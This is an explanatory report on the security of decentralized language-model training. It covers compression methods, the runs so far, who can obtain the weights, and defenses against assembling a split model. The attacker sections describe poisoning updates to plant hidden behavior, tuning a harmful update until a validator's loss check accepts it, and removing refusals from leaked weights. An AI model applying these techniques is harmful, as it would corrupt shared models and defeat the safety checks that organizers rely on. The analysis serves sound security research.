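# Security of Decentralized AI Training over the Open Internet

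## How a model is trained over the open internet, and who takes part

In decentralized AI training, many computers with different owners train one AI model together, exchanging their results over ordinary internet connections. A company usually trains a large model in a single data center, where it controls thousands of identical chips and the very fast cables between them. Since 2024, several young companies, including Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI, Pluralis and Macrocosmos, have trained language models across scattered machines instead.

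A contributor is anyone who lends computing power to such a run, whether from one graphics card (GPU) at home or a rented server with eight. Research papers also call contributors peers, nodes, workers or miners. A whitelisted run admits only contributors whom the organizers have approved, while a permissionless run takes anyone who meets the technical requirements. A company with its own data center can vet its staff and inspect its machines, but the organizers of a decentralized run rely on hardware they have never seen to handle either the model itself or the updates to it.

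### One training step

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Anyone who has all the weights can run, alter or publish the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training.

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The computer takes a batch of text, predicts each next token and sums up its errors in one number, the loss. It then works backward through the model to find how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. These values form the gradient, which has one number for each weight. An algorithm called the optimizer then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

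To train faster, developers split the batch across many machines. In the simplest arrangement, data-parallel training, each machine holds the whole model and trains it on different text. At each step, the machines average their gradients and apply the same update, so their copies stay identical.

Averaging the gradients requires fast links. Prime Intellect's model INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights, so one gradient takes up 40 GB in four-byte numbers. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* that the bandwidth between their machines was 500 megabits to 4 gigabits a second. At the lower speed, sending one gradient takes almost eleven minutes, while the computation for one step took about 23 seconds. A data-center network at 3.2 terabits a second sends the same 40 GB in a tenth of a second. The real gap is wider because the usual way of averaging sends roughly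 twice the gradient's volume over each machine's link, according to *Agora*, the report on Pluralis's training system by Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026).

Step-by-step averaging also requires every machine to stay connected. In standard software, if one machine drops out during an exchange, the exchange stalls and the whole job aborts. Data centers handle this by restarting from the last checkpoint. Meta's Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Avraham and colleagues report that volunteers' machines leave every few minutes, so a volunteer run that restarted each time would hardly advance.

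### Fewer exchanges, and smaller ones

Engineers can reduce the traffic by exchanging updates less often or by sending less each time. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), exchanges updates less often. Each contributor starts from the shared weights θ, trains alone for H steps to reach its own weights θᵣ, and sends only the difference, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ. This difference, called the pseudo-gradient, serves as a gradient but combines the changes from many steps. The contributors average their pseudo-gradients, and a second optimizer uses the average to update θ.

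In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million weights with H = 500, so they communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data-parallel training with the same computation. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The largest model tested had 400 million weights, so the tests did not show whether the method would work at useful sizes.

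INTELLECT-1, at 25 times that size, was the first large test. Its contributors trained alone for 100 steps, about 38 minutes, and then rounded each number in the pseudo-gradient from 32 bits to 8 before exchanging it. Exchanging 100 times less often, with a quarter of the data each time, gives the 400-fold reduction in data sent that Jaghouar and colleagues report. The median exchange took 103 seconds when all machines were in the United States and 469 seconds when they spanned three continents. In the worldwide setting, the GPUs still spent 83% of the time computing.

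Nous Research took the second route with DeMo (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024), in which machines still exchange data at every step but send far less of it. Each machine keeps its own momentum, a running average of its past gradients, and cuts it into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image compression also uses, and sends only the k largest of the 4,096 resulting values in each block. It subtracts what it sent from its local momentum, so the rest can still go out later. On a model of about 1 billion weights with k = 16, each GPU sent 55 MB per step, compared with 2,417 MB in ordinary training, and the model scored slightly higher than the ordinarily trained one on all three benchmarks.

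Nous Research built its DisTrO family of optimizers on the same idea. According to the company's *Democratizing AI*, the version in its Psyche training network can send just the sign of each chosen value, which shrinks the messages by a further factor of more than three. It also lets machines begin the next step while updates from the last one are still in transit. Nous claims that DisTrO reduces communication by a total factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In a preliminary report on DisTrO, it acknowledged that it did not fully know why the method works so well.

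SparseLoCo combines both routes. Adding DeMo-style selection to DiLoCo without other changes had hurt the model badly. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) avoided this by having each contributor store what it has not yet sent. The contributor adds its new pseudo-gradient Δᵣ to this leftover eᵣ, giving bᵣ = βeᵣ + Δᵣ, where β (0.95 in the experiments) makes old leftovers fade. It sends sᵣ, the largest entries of bᵣ in coarse 2-bit form, and stores the rest, eᵣ₊₁ = bᵣ − sᵣ, for the next round. All contributors then update the shared weights with the average, θ ← θ − α · mean(sᵣ), where α sets the size of the update.

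With eight workers and a model of 512 million weights, this meant that each worker made 163 transfers of 17 MB, or under 3 GB in all. Ordinary training took 2,445 transfers of about 1 GB, or about 2.5 TB per worker. The final losses were nearly the same, at 2.70 and 2.69 respectively. DiLoCo sent about 84 GB and ended with a loss of 2.76.

### One round, in order

A round is one cycle of local training followed by the exchange and averaging of updates. Covenant AI used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. This model is a good example because *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage of a round.

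1. Every contributor begins with the same weights. It has already downloaded the pieces of text assigned to it.
2. It trains alone for 20 minutes, which covers 30 steps and about 12 million tokens, on a server with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.
3. It computes its pseudo-gradient and compresses it. From every 4,096 numbers it keeps 64, each as a 2-bit value with a 12-bit note of its position. That makes 896 bits in place of 131,072, a saving of 146 times.
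4. It uploads the result to its own folder in a cloud storage service, and the other participants can read it there.
5. A validator, meaning a party that checks or scores contributors' work, picks the updates that will count, at most 20 per round. The scoring mechanism, Gauntlet, also steers the rewards.
6. All contributors download the chosen updates, rescale them so that no unusually large one dominates, average them and apply the average to their weights. Everyone now holds the same new model, and the next round starts.

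Everything apart from the 20 minutes of computation took 70 seconds on average, so the GPUs were busy about 94.5% of the time. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted. At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run.

Training also needs a coordinator to keep the list of participants and assign their next tasks. The coordinator may be an ordinary server or a program on a blockchain. Psyche's runs on the Solana blockchain. It draws the random number that decides who trains on which data, and it groups the training steps into blocks of, for example, 500, so that newcomers can fetch a checkpoint and join between blocks. INTELLECT-1 used a simpler setup, in which machines passed updates directly to one another in a ring over a private network. When a new machine joined, the others generally paused for the 30 to 60 minutes it needed to copy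 the model from one of them.

### Three ways to divide the work

INTELLECT-1, Consilience (Nous's 40-billion-weight model on Psyche) and Covenant-72B are all data-parallel, meaning that each contributor holds the entire model and therefore receives its weights. This tolerates departures well because any contributor can replace any other, but each contributor needs a machine big enough for the whole model. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, estimates that a server fit for Covenant-72B rents for about $50 an hour, and objects that such a run is permissionless only in its protocol because almost nobody can afford to join. Cruz works on a competing design at Macrocosmos, but the hardware requirement comes from Covenant itself.

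That competing design is pipeline-parallel training. The organizers cut the model's layers into consecutive stages, and each contributor holds one stage. Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis trained with its Agora system, had seven. In that run, a lightweight program called the trainer sent a text sample to a machine with the first stage and got back activations, the intermediate numbers that the next stage needs as input. The trainer passed these to a machine with the second stage, and so on until a machine with the seventh computed the loss. It then passed gradients back through the same machines in reverse order. Each machine computed the gradient for its own weights and did not share it. Once the machines of a stage had together processed 2,048 samples, each updated its weights. Every 20 updates, they averaged a small part of those weights to keep their copies from drifting apart.

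The traffic problem is different here because activations cross the internet for every sample. Pluralis compresses them about a hundredfold. Macrocosmos cut each transfer in its Orion-100B run from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB. The method lets small machines take part. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, worked on Pluralis-8B, and Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures. By their measurements, the run used its computing power 63% as efficiently as a data center with H100 GPUs would have, and its loss stayed close to that of a centralized reference run.

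The third arrangement is used for reinforcement learning, in which an already trained language model improves by attempting tasks and learning from the attempts that succeed. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that started from an existing open model, QwQ-32B, and used mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Outside contributors ran the current model to produce rollouts, the answers used as training data. Validators controlled by Prime Intellect checked the rollouts, and a trusted central cluster computed the updates. The cluster then sent the new weights (62 GB) to the contributors, which took 14 minutes on average.

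Those contributors always worked with weights at least two steps old. In a test on a smaller model, delays of up to four steps did no visible harm. Separating rollout production from training also suits outside contributors, because producing the rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computation as training, and machines can do it without communicating with each other.

### The runs so far

The table lists the main runs in rough order of date, with model sizes in billions (B) of weights. Dates and token counts for the three Pluralis runs come from Pluralis' *What is Agora?*. Its token count for Pluralis-8B is a little above the 500 billion in the research paper. The entry for Nous's first public run comes from Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*.

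| Run | Date | Tokens trained | Who could join | Did a contributor hold the full weights? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nous DisTrO run (15B) | 2024 | – (over 11,000 steps) | Five named hardware partners | Yes | Nous Research |
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | October–November 2024 | 1 trillion | Whitelisted | Yes | Jaghouar and colleagues; Lidin and colleagues |
| Templar-1B | 2025 (paper) | – | Permissionless | Yes | Lidin and colleagues |
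| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | May 2025 (report) | Reinforcement learning on an existing model | Permissionless for producing rollouts; training and checking closed | Yes | Jaghouar and colleagues |
| Psyche Consilience (40B) | 2025 onward | 20 trillion planned; 1.2 trillion at the checkpoint that Covenant AI tested | Whitelisted | Yes | Nous Research; Lidin and colleagues |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 36.6 billion | Pluralis's community, home GPUs included | No, one stage each | Pluralis |
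| Covenant-72B | March 2026 (report) | 1.1 trillion | Permissionless | Yes | Lidin and colleagues |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 531.8 billion | Permissionless | No, one of seven stages each | Avraham and colleagues; Pluralis |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 1.1 billion | No outsiders; 48 rented GPUs | No, one of 16 stages per GPU | Cruz |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 62.4 billion | Pluralis's community, home GPUs included | No, one stage each | Pluralis |

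Decentralized training runs were often not open to strangers. INTELLECT-1 used 30 independent providers, but Prime Intellect admitted them by whitelist, and Consilience is whitelisted too. Nous's 15B run used hardware from Oracle, Lambda Labs, Northern Data, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster. Orion-100B, the largest model in the table, trained for about two days on 48 GPUs that Macrocosmos rented in five American data centers, and Cruz lists permissionless participation as future work. These runs are good evidence that training can work with slow links and changing membership, but weak evidence about dishonest participants, because the organizers chose all the participants.

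Permissionless runs also have gatekeepers. A machine could join Pluralis-8B only after the Authorizer, a service controlled by Pluralis, verified the contributor's software and assigned the machine a stage. Covenant-72B let anyone with the hardware submit updates, but a validator chose which ones were used.

These runs remain small by the standards of leading AI companies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* puts Pluralis's 8B model, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience about a thousandfold behind centralized training in compute. Covenant-72B has since narrowed the gap somewhat. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a data center on nearly twice as many tokens. Lidin and colleagues caution that the two models differ in data and training recipe, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests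 that a permissionless run can now produce a model good enough to be worth tampering with.

### Who might attack a run, and why

An attacker may want to obtain the weights, damage the model, get paid for work they didn't do, or stop the run. How easily they can do each depends on their role in the run.

- A contributor to a data-parallel run gets the weights simply by joining; in a pipeline-parallel run it would have to collect the other stages as well. A contributor can also send updates or data meant to damage the model or plant hidden behavior in it, which is poisoning. Where there are rewards, the temptation is free-riding, or collecting them without doing the work. INTELLECT-2 had checks against workers who cut answers short to save computation, picked easy problems or quietly used a smaller model. Leaving can do harm too: when 4 of INTELLECT-1's 12 machines dropped out at once, apparently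 by accident, the team had to go back to a checkpoint.

- A validator decides whose work counts and, in runs with rewards, who earns. A corrupt one could approve an accomplice's worthless updates for a share of the pay, let a poisoned update through, or reject honest work until contributors gave up.

- The coordinator usually has the widest powers. It can admit or exclude participants, hand out the work and halt the run, and its operator often supplies the software that contributors install. For the operator the weights are seldom hard to get, since it commonly stores the checkpoints, as Pluralis did. Contributors then have to trust it to share the model as promised. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the central services behind INTELLECT-2 were potential single points of failure, which also makes them a target for everyone else.

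- An outsider has no role in the run and may simply want it to stop, for instance by flooding its servers with requests. Prime Intellect kept its workers' internet addresses hidden from one another and limited how often any address could query its servers. Macrocosmos had a harder start. In June 2025 it opened a permissionless run with a target of 15 billion weights, and Cruz recalls that the system "fell over almost immediately", partly from overload and partly from adversarial attacks. The company went back to a model a tenth of that size.

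## Why every participant in data-parallel training receives the weights

In a data-parallel run, each contributor calculates its update as a change from the current shared model, so it must hold the whole model before it can do any useful work. Compressing or encrypting the traffic between machines does not remove this requirement, because it comes from how updates are calculated.

### Computing an update takes the whole model

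A contributor needs θₜ, the shared weights at the start of round t, both to begin training and to compute the pseudo-gradient it reports afterward, Δᵣ = θₜ − θᵣ.

The local steps in between need every layer. Covenant-72B has 80 layers, and a text passes through all of them before the model makes a prediction. To compute the gradient for layer 40, a machine needs the activations from layers 1 to 39 and the gradients from layers 41 to 80. A contributor that trains alone for 20 minutes must therefore have all 80 layers. Each of the eight GPUs in its server stores only part of the weights, but one party controls the server and so has all of them. In pipeline-parallel runs, a machine doesn't need every layer because it fetches activations from other machines for every sample.

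At the end of the round, every contributor computes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − αₜ · mₜ

where mₜ is the average of the compressed updates that the validator selected and αₜ sets the size of the step. All contributors start from the same θₜ and apply the same average, so they all end up with the same new model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, the paper that introduced Gauntlet, give a slightly more general form of this rule, which also covers DiLoCo and DeMo.

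If organizers computed the average on a private server and kept the result, contributors would have no current model to train from. In a simulation by Lidin and colleagues, one contributor paused for three rounds and then continued from its outdated model. Its rating soon fell below that of a contributor that had kept up. Organizers could withhold only the final average, but this would protect little. Contributors to Covenant-72B, for example, would still have had the model from the second-to-last of about 6,190 rounds.

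Gauntlet gives contributors an incentive to keep an accurate copy of the weights. In each round of the Templar-1B run, each contributor sent the validator two numbers from every tensor (a block of weights). The validator lowered the contributor's score if these differed from its own values by more than about three update steps on average. An earlier version of the system let the copies drift apart somewhat, but the team dropped this because the validator could not distinguish a bad update from a different starting model when a result was poor.

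### How a newcomer catches up

Runs that let participants join partway through must also send them the current model. INTELLECT-1 usually paused while a new machine copied the model, but Jaghouar and colleagues also tested letting the others keep training during the download. The new machine skipped that round's training, reported a pseudo-gradient of zero and began training in the next round. This worked, but the new machines' loss rose a little at first, so the team preferred to pause.

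A newcomer to Templar-1B could load a checkpoint and then replay the averaged updates from all later rounds in order, so the team rarely had to save checkpoints. The validator with the largest stake (tokens it had deposited as a guarantee of good conduct) told newcomers where to find a checkpoint. The stored updates took little space because Templar-1B kept only the sign of each number in the average. For 1.2 billion weights, that is about 150 MB a round, compared with 2.4 GB for the weights themselves at 16 bits each. According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, the largest-stake validator also kept the checkpoints for Covenant-72B, and contributors that fell out of step used them too.

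### What compression leaves out

In Covenant-72B, for example, compressing updates does little to protect the weights. The model's 72,747,327,488 weights form about 17.8 million blocks of 4,096, and a compressed update contains 64 numbers from each block, at 14 bits each.

| Item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 72.7 billion × 16 bits | 145 GB |
| One uncompressed update | 72.7 billion × 32 bits | 291 GB |
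| One compressed update | 17.8 million × 64 × 14 bits | 2.0 GB |
| Largest possible round | 20 compressed updates | 40 GB |
| Average round | 16.9 compressed updates | 34 GB |

Someone who intercepts an update gets everything the contributor adds to the shared model in that round, even though the update omits 63 of every 64 numbers the contributor computed. The contributor keeps the omitted numbers on its own machine, and they affect the shared weights only if it sends them in a later round. Its optimizer's running averages also stay on its machine, and the update rule does not need them.

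The shared model is therefore exactly the starting weights minus everything that the selected updates have changed since. With θ₀ as any checkpoint, the model n rounds later is

θₙ = θ₀ − (α₀m₀ + α₁m₁ + … + αₙ₋₁mₙ₋₁)

Anyone who has one checkpoint, the selected updates and the settings for combining them can rebuild every later model just as the contributors do. They can also recover earlier models by adding the changes back instead of subtracting them. Contributors know the settings because they have to apply them. When progress stalled late in the run, Covenant AI lowered one of them, α, from 1 to 0.65, and Lidin and colleagues have published the value.

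Compression reduces the data sent each round, but five average rounds of updates still add up to more than the model's full 145 GB. Over the whole run, the selected updates came to roughly 208 TB, about 1,400 times the size of the finished weights. An observer could apply each round's updates and then delete them, so it would not have to store them all.

### Who else can read the updates

INTELLECT-1 sent its traffic over an encrypted private network, which stopped outsiders from reading the updates, but the approved contributors still had the complete model.

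Covenant AI's runs were much more open. Each contributor posted the location of its storage folder and a key for reading it on the blockchain, which Lidin and colleagues describe as public. Covenant AI presents this as an advantage because it leaves transparent, time-stamped records of who contributed what.

The same openness would let someone follow the run without contributing anything. They would need a checkpoint to start from, and Covenant AI published the first one while the run was still going. *Covenant72B*, the model's download page, later offered a second, made after 420 billion tokens, under a license that allows almost any use. From there the observer would have to download at most 40 GB every 20 minutes, which takes a connection of about 265 megabits a second. Applying the updates is simple arithmetic and does not require a server with eight B200 GPUs, so the cost of such a server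 keeps most people from contributing and earning rewards but not from getting the model. It is unclear whether anyone did this, and the free checkpoints left little reason to.

### Workers that only generate answers

Outside contributors can receive the weights in reinforcement learning even when they don't compute updates. In INTELLECT-2, a trusted cluster did all the training and the outsiders only produced rollouts. But a worker has to run the current model to produce a rollout, and Prime Intellect's software loaded the whole model on the worker's machine.

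Jaghouar and colleagues organized the work into steps of 4,096 rollouts, 16 answers to each of 256 problems. In each step, the cluster used the rollouts for eight optimizer updates and then sent every worker the full 62 GB of new weights, so workers did not have to replay the updates.

Prime Intellect's relay servers accepted connections only from machines active in the run and stored only the last five checkpoints, but workers could still keep what they had downloaded. Each worker's software also had to confirm that its copy was exact by comparing a checksum, a short fingerprint of the assembled file, with the one from the cluster, because workers risked a penalty for rollouts made with the wrong weights. Anyone with suitable hardware could join as a worker and so, in practice, obtain the model.

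INTELLECT-2's workers gained little that they could not already download, because the model improved only slightly on QwQ-32B, the public model it started from. It scored 78.8 to QwQ-32B's 76.6 on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems and 67.8 to 66.1 on a coding benchmark, and it did slightly worse at following instructions. If an organization used the same setup to improve an unpublished model, the first broadcast would give every worker that model's weights.

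### What the organizers can no longer do

A company that trains a model in its own data center can test it before deciding whether to publish the weights, sell access or keep the model to itself. The organizers of a data-parallel run have given the weights to every participant before they can make that decision.

The organizers cannot recall the model, because stopping the coordinator ends the training but does not delete any copies. In a whitelisted run they at least know whom to ask, and they could bind contributors by contract. Covenant AI could not even say exactly how many parties had received the model. Lidin and colleagues note that its count of 70 contributors is a minimum, because it is based on blockchain identifiers, which can change hands.

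Safety tests also come too late to prevent release, because contributors already have the current model by the time a test finds a dangerous ability in it. The organizers can still stop the run before the model becomes more capable, and frequent tests would limit how much it could gain between tests. But gains can come quickly. Covenant-72B's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, rose from 62.5% to 67.1% in the last 90 rounds, when the team switched to better data. Those rounds took about 20 minutes of computation each, or 30 hours in total.

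Contributors can also avoid or remove a model's safeguards. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests in a tuning stage after the main training, and contributors hold the version from before that stage. Covenant AI tuned its chat model offline after the distributed run, and Prime Intellect also tuned INTELLECT-1 after its run. Even if a team built in refusals from the start, anyone with the weights could remove them with further training. A company that keeps its weights private can also filter requests and close abusive users' accounts, but these controls work only while users have to go through its servers.

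### The reply that the models were always meant to be public

The organizers can answer that they never intended to keep these models secret. Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-1's final and intermediate weights, training data and code, and also released INTELLECT-2. Covenant AI published Covenant-72B's weights. Jaghouar and colleagues also argue that openness is safer, because the risk of misuse or capture grows when a few companies and states control the most capable models. They see open models as the best counterweight. Developers in the United States may still publish weights. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), policymakers in Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against it.

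In the runs so far, getting the weights early has given contributors little advantage, because everyone could download them, including the untuned versions, a few weeks or months later. The models were also not especially powerful. Covenant-72B scores about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, so a malicious contributor gained hardly any new ability by joining.

The objection about safety testing still holds. An organizer that plans to publish the weights can normally decide not to, but a data-parallel run forces it to commit before anyone knows what the finished model can do. This matters little at the scale of Covenant-72B but more in larger runs.

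Contributors can also misuse the weights while training is under way, even if the organizers plan to release them afterward. Gauntlet scores an update by how much it lowers the model's loss on a small sample of text. A contributor with the same model can run much the same test privately and adjust a harmful update until it scores well.

Data-parallel training does not suit an organizer that wants to earn money from exclusive access to its model, or that must keep the model secret because it is dangerous. Such an organizer would need to split the model so that no contributor holds all of it, or keep the weights inside enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor meant to hide their contents from the machine's owner.

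## Splitting a model so that no participant holds all of it

In a pipeline-parallel run, each contributor holds one stage of the model instead of all the weights. However, the stages have to exchange large amounts of data for every text, and a contributor may be able to collect the stages one at a time. Engineers have reduced the traffic at the model sizes tried so far. Researchers have tested the main defense against collecting the stages only in simulation.

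### How the stages train together

Pluralis divided the 32 layers of Pluralis-8B into seven stages. The first stage has six layers and the table that turns tokens into vectors. The five middle stages have four layers each, and the last has six layers and the matrix that turns the final activations into predictions. Each worker is a machine with one GPU and stores one stage. The trainer stores no weights and needs no GPU, but it relays all activations and gradients between workers.

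Avraham and colleagues describe how the trainer and workers share the memory that training needs. After the forward pass on a text, each worker deletes its intermediate results, while the trainer saves the activations that went into each stage. During the backward pass, the trainer sends each worker its saved input again, along with the gradient from the stage after it, and the worker recomputes what it deleted. This makes workers easy to replace, but they have to run the forward pass twice.

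A trainer handles one text at a time, so a single trainer would leave six of the seven stages idle. Pluralis ran 745 trainers at once to keep the GPUs busy.

Several workers store copies of each stage to share the work and replace machines that leave. This design comes from SWARM parallelism, which Max Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023. An ordinary pipeline has a fixed chain of machines, and losing one breaks the chain. In SWARM parallelism, the sender picks a path for each batch from the available machines and gives faster machines more work. Agora's trainers work similarly, looking for new workers about every 30 seconds and skipping those that fail. In Pluralis's earlier run, Node0-7.5B, the sender gave work to newcomers first to measure their speed. A stream of slow newcomers then held up the whole run, according to Snewin in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, so Pluralis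 changed the method to send work to newcomers last.

The copies of a stage are never quite identical, because workers average only 5% of the weights at a time and take 400 updates to cover them all. The trainer must therefore send the backward pass to the same worker that ran the forward pass. In a test with a model of about 1 billion weights, sending it to any available copy instead left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

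### Making the traffic small enough

Pluralis-8B produces 5,120 numbers for every token at each boundary between stages. For one text of 4,096 tokens, that is 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send over the 200-megabit-per-second connection that Pluralis required of contributors. A worker in a middle stage typically needed about 0.3 seconds to compute its part.

The methods for compressing data-parallel updates do not solve this problem, because errors in the activations accumulate as they pass through later layers. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan et al., 2025) describes a lossless compression method, which Pluralis also calls Protocol Models.

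The method uses the fact that each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds its output to the activations it receives. After layer l, the activations are

X_l = X₀ + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer l)

Each output is the product of some intermediate values and a final matrix W with 5,120 columns. A Subspace Network requires every such matrix to have the form W = ZUᵀ, where Z contains the weights that training adjusts and U is a matrix, shared by all layers, with 5,120 rows and about 51 columns. The columns of U have length one and are perpendicular to one another, so UᵀU is the identity matrix.

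Everything the layers add can therefore be written as AUᵀ, where A has only 51 numbers per token. The sender subtracts the fixed part of the starting activations, which the receiver also knows, and multiplies the rest by U. This leaves A, because AUᵀU = A. The receiver multiplies A by Uᵀ and adds the fixed part back to recover the original activations, up to rounding. This cuts traffic a hundredfold, and the same method compresses the gradients on the way back.

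This compression restricts what the model can learn. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion adjustable weights, whereas an unrestricted model with the same layer sizes would have about 12 billion. In the test at 1 billion weights, the loss still matched that of a centrally trained reference. The comparison for Pluralis-8B provides less evidence about the effect of compression because the reference run was compressed in the same way, so it measured the effect of slow links and departing machines. Ramasinghe and colleagues report that their method worked on links as slow as 80 megabits a second and matched the convergence of data-center systems.

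Macrocosmos developed a different method for IOTA, its pipeline-parallel training system. Early versions forced the activations through a narrow layer at each boundary, which hurt training. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) attributes this mainly to broken residual connections, the paths that carry a layer's input past the layer to be added to its output. The company's later design, ResBM, keeps such a path open across the boundary. It learns the compression during training with standard optimizers, rather than fixing a subspace in advance. *ResBM* (2026) reports 128-fold compression with no slowdown in convergence on models of up to 2 billion weights, and better results than Subspace Networks at similar compression.

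In Orion-100B, Macrocosmos used ResBM to compress the activations 64-fold. Cruz reports that the run trained at about 65% of the speed of GPUs in one data center. Each of its 16 stages needed only one A100 GPU, at about $1.25 an hour. The run used 1.1 billion training tokens, too few to show whether this compression would make a finished 100-billion-weight model worse.

### Collecting the stages one at a time

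A contributor to a 16-stage run starts with about a sixteenth of the model but can leave and return under another identity. Suppose that every new identity gets a random stage. An attacker who already has j stages draws a new one with probability (16 − j)/16, so they need 16/(16 − j) assignments on average to find the next. Adding these up for j = 0 to 15 gives

16 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16) ≈ 54

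The first eight stages take about 11 assignments, and the last stage alone takes 16. An attacker with several machines can go through the assignments faster. The protection therefore depends largely on what a new identity costs.

In Pluralis-8B, outsiders could join only the five middle stages. With random placement, an attacker would have needed about 11 assignments to see all five. Pluralis's Authorizer instead sent each machine to a stage short of capacity. This kept contributors from choosing their stage, but the shortages moved as machines came and went, so a returning machine could be sent to a different stage. Of the 208 clients admitted, counted by internet address, 106 got in more than once. The median wait among admitted clients was 5.8 hours, in a run that lasted 40 days. There is no sign that any of them were collecting stages, and dropped connections explain many of the returns.

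An attacker would also have had to do little training work, because a machine joining Pluralis-8B got the weights of its stage before it contributed anything. It downloaded the stage from cloud storage, and for the next 400 updates, or about five and a half hours, it received the averaged weights of the other copies but no texts to process. Pluralis added this delay to keep outdated weights from damaging the run.

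The five middle stages contain 20 of the 32 layers. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that an attacker with a large part of a model could freeze that part and train only the missing part. They do not give a cost for this.

Colluding contributors do not need to rejoin. Five who hold different middle stages could exchange files, and the organizers would have no reliable way to notice.

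### Whether old pieces still fit

An attacker who collects stages over several days gets them from different points in training, but evidence from the runs suggests that stages saved hours apart would still work together.

Node0-7.5B saved each stage's checkpoint by clock time because the stages did not stay at the same update number. Snewin also reports that newcomers could join the run with weights up to five rounds old. For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues compared the company's own copies of each stage every 500 updates, or roughly every seven hours. Over 500 updates, a stage's average weights changed slightly less than its copies differed from one another at any one time. Trainers constantly mixed these copies and the model still trained well, so it already tolerated mismatches about as large as those from seven hours of training.

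This is inferred from the run's statistics, not tested on a stolen model. Pieces saved weeks apart would fit together less well, especially early in training, and the attacker might have to repair the assembled model with some further training. Long and colleagues assume that this repair is easy. They estimate that, without further defenses, an attacker would spend almost nothing to collect every stage compared with the cost of training.

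### Changing the weights so that old pieces stop fitting

Their defense, Unextractable Protocol Models, repeatedly changes the weights on both sides of each boundary in ways that cancel out. In the simplest case, one stage ends by multiplying its activations by a matrix V, and the next begins by multiplying them by a matrix U. Together they apply VU. The first stage draws a random invertible matrix T and sends T and its inverse to the next stage. One side replaces V with VT and the other replaces U with T⁻¹U. Since

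(VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU

the model gives the same answers as before. Both stages then delete T, and some time later they repeat the procedure with a new one.

After t changes, the first stage has V·T₁T₂…Tₜ. An attacker who saves it and later gets the next stage after change t′ finds that the matrices no longer cancel. To join the pieces, they must insert the missing product

B = Tₜ₊₁Tₜ₊₂…Tₜ′

The attacker knows Tₜ′ because they were present for the last change, but they don't know the earlier factors. They can join the pieces only if the two changes were consecutive. To prevent this, the scheme makes new participants wait for two changes before they receive a stage.

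The defense is stronger for transformers because their residual connections carry activations from one end of a stage to the other, so at least one matrix in each stage depends on the changes at both boundaries. An attacker who can bridge only consecutive changes must therefore obtain all the stages within three changes, and cannot join neighboring pairs collected at different times.

Long and colleagues estimate the chance of this for a run with S stages and R copies of each, where the attacker controls a share p of a large pool of machines and the system assigns places at random for every change. Over n changes, the chance is approximately

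(n − 2) × (3pR)ˢ

as long as 3pR is small. For a run shaped like Orion-100B, with 16 stages and three copies of each, their unsimplified formula gives an attacker with 1% of the pool about a 3-in-100-trillion chance per day if the weights change every 30 seconds. With 10% of the pool, the chance rises to about 68% per day. The defense thus depends heavily on keeping any one party's share small.

### What the defense assumes

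Contributors apply the transformations themselves, so the scheme relies on them to delete each T. In a system like Agora, where any copy of one stage may exchange data with any copy of the next, all the copies on both sides would need the same T. With three copies of each stage, six machines would know each T, and one dishonest machine could save it.

The probability estimate also leaves out machines that stay in place and save every T. A machine in a middle stage takes part in the changes at both of its boundaries, so in a 16-stage model, eight colluding machines in alternate stages would see the changes at all 15 boundaries. They could later use the saved changes to adjust the weights of the other eight stages to fit, whenever they collected those weights. This follows from the algebra above, although ordinary training would cause some mismatch between old and new weights.

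The scheme does not protect against colluders who hold all the stages at the same moment, because the transformations cancel for them as they do for the honest system. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest, but a dishonest minority could still hold every stage. With 16 stages and three copies of each, 16 colluders placed one per stage would have the whole model while filling only a third of the 48 places. With more copies per stage, the same 16 would be a smaller share.

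Long and colleagues also assume secure connections and a way to verify that participants return valid activations, a task for methods such as SENTINEL. They acknowledge that splitting the weights creates safety risks. If no one has the full weights, no one can inspect or disable them in the usual way, and people could use the same protection to host harmful models. They suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behavior and enforce rules for its use.

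### The tests so far

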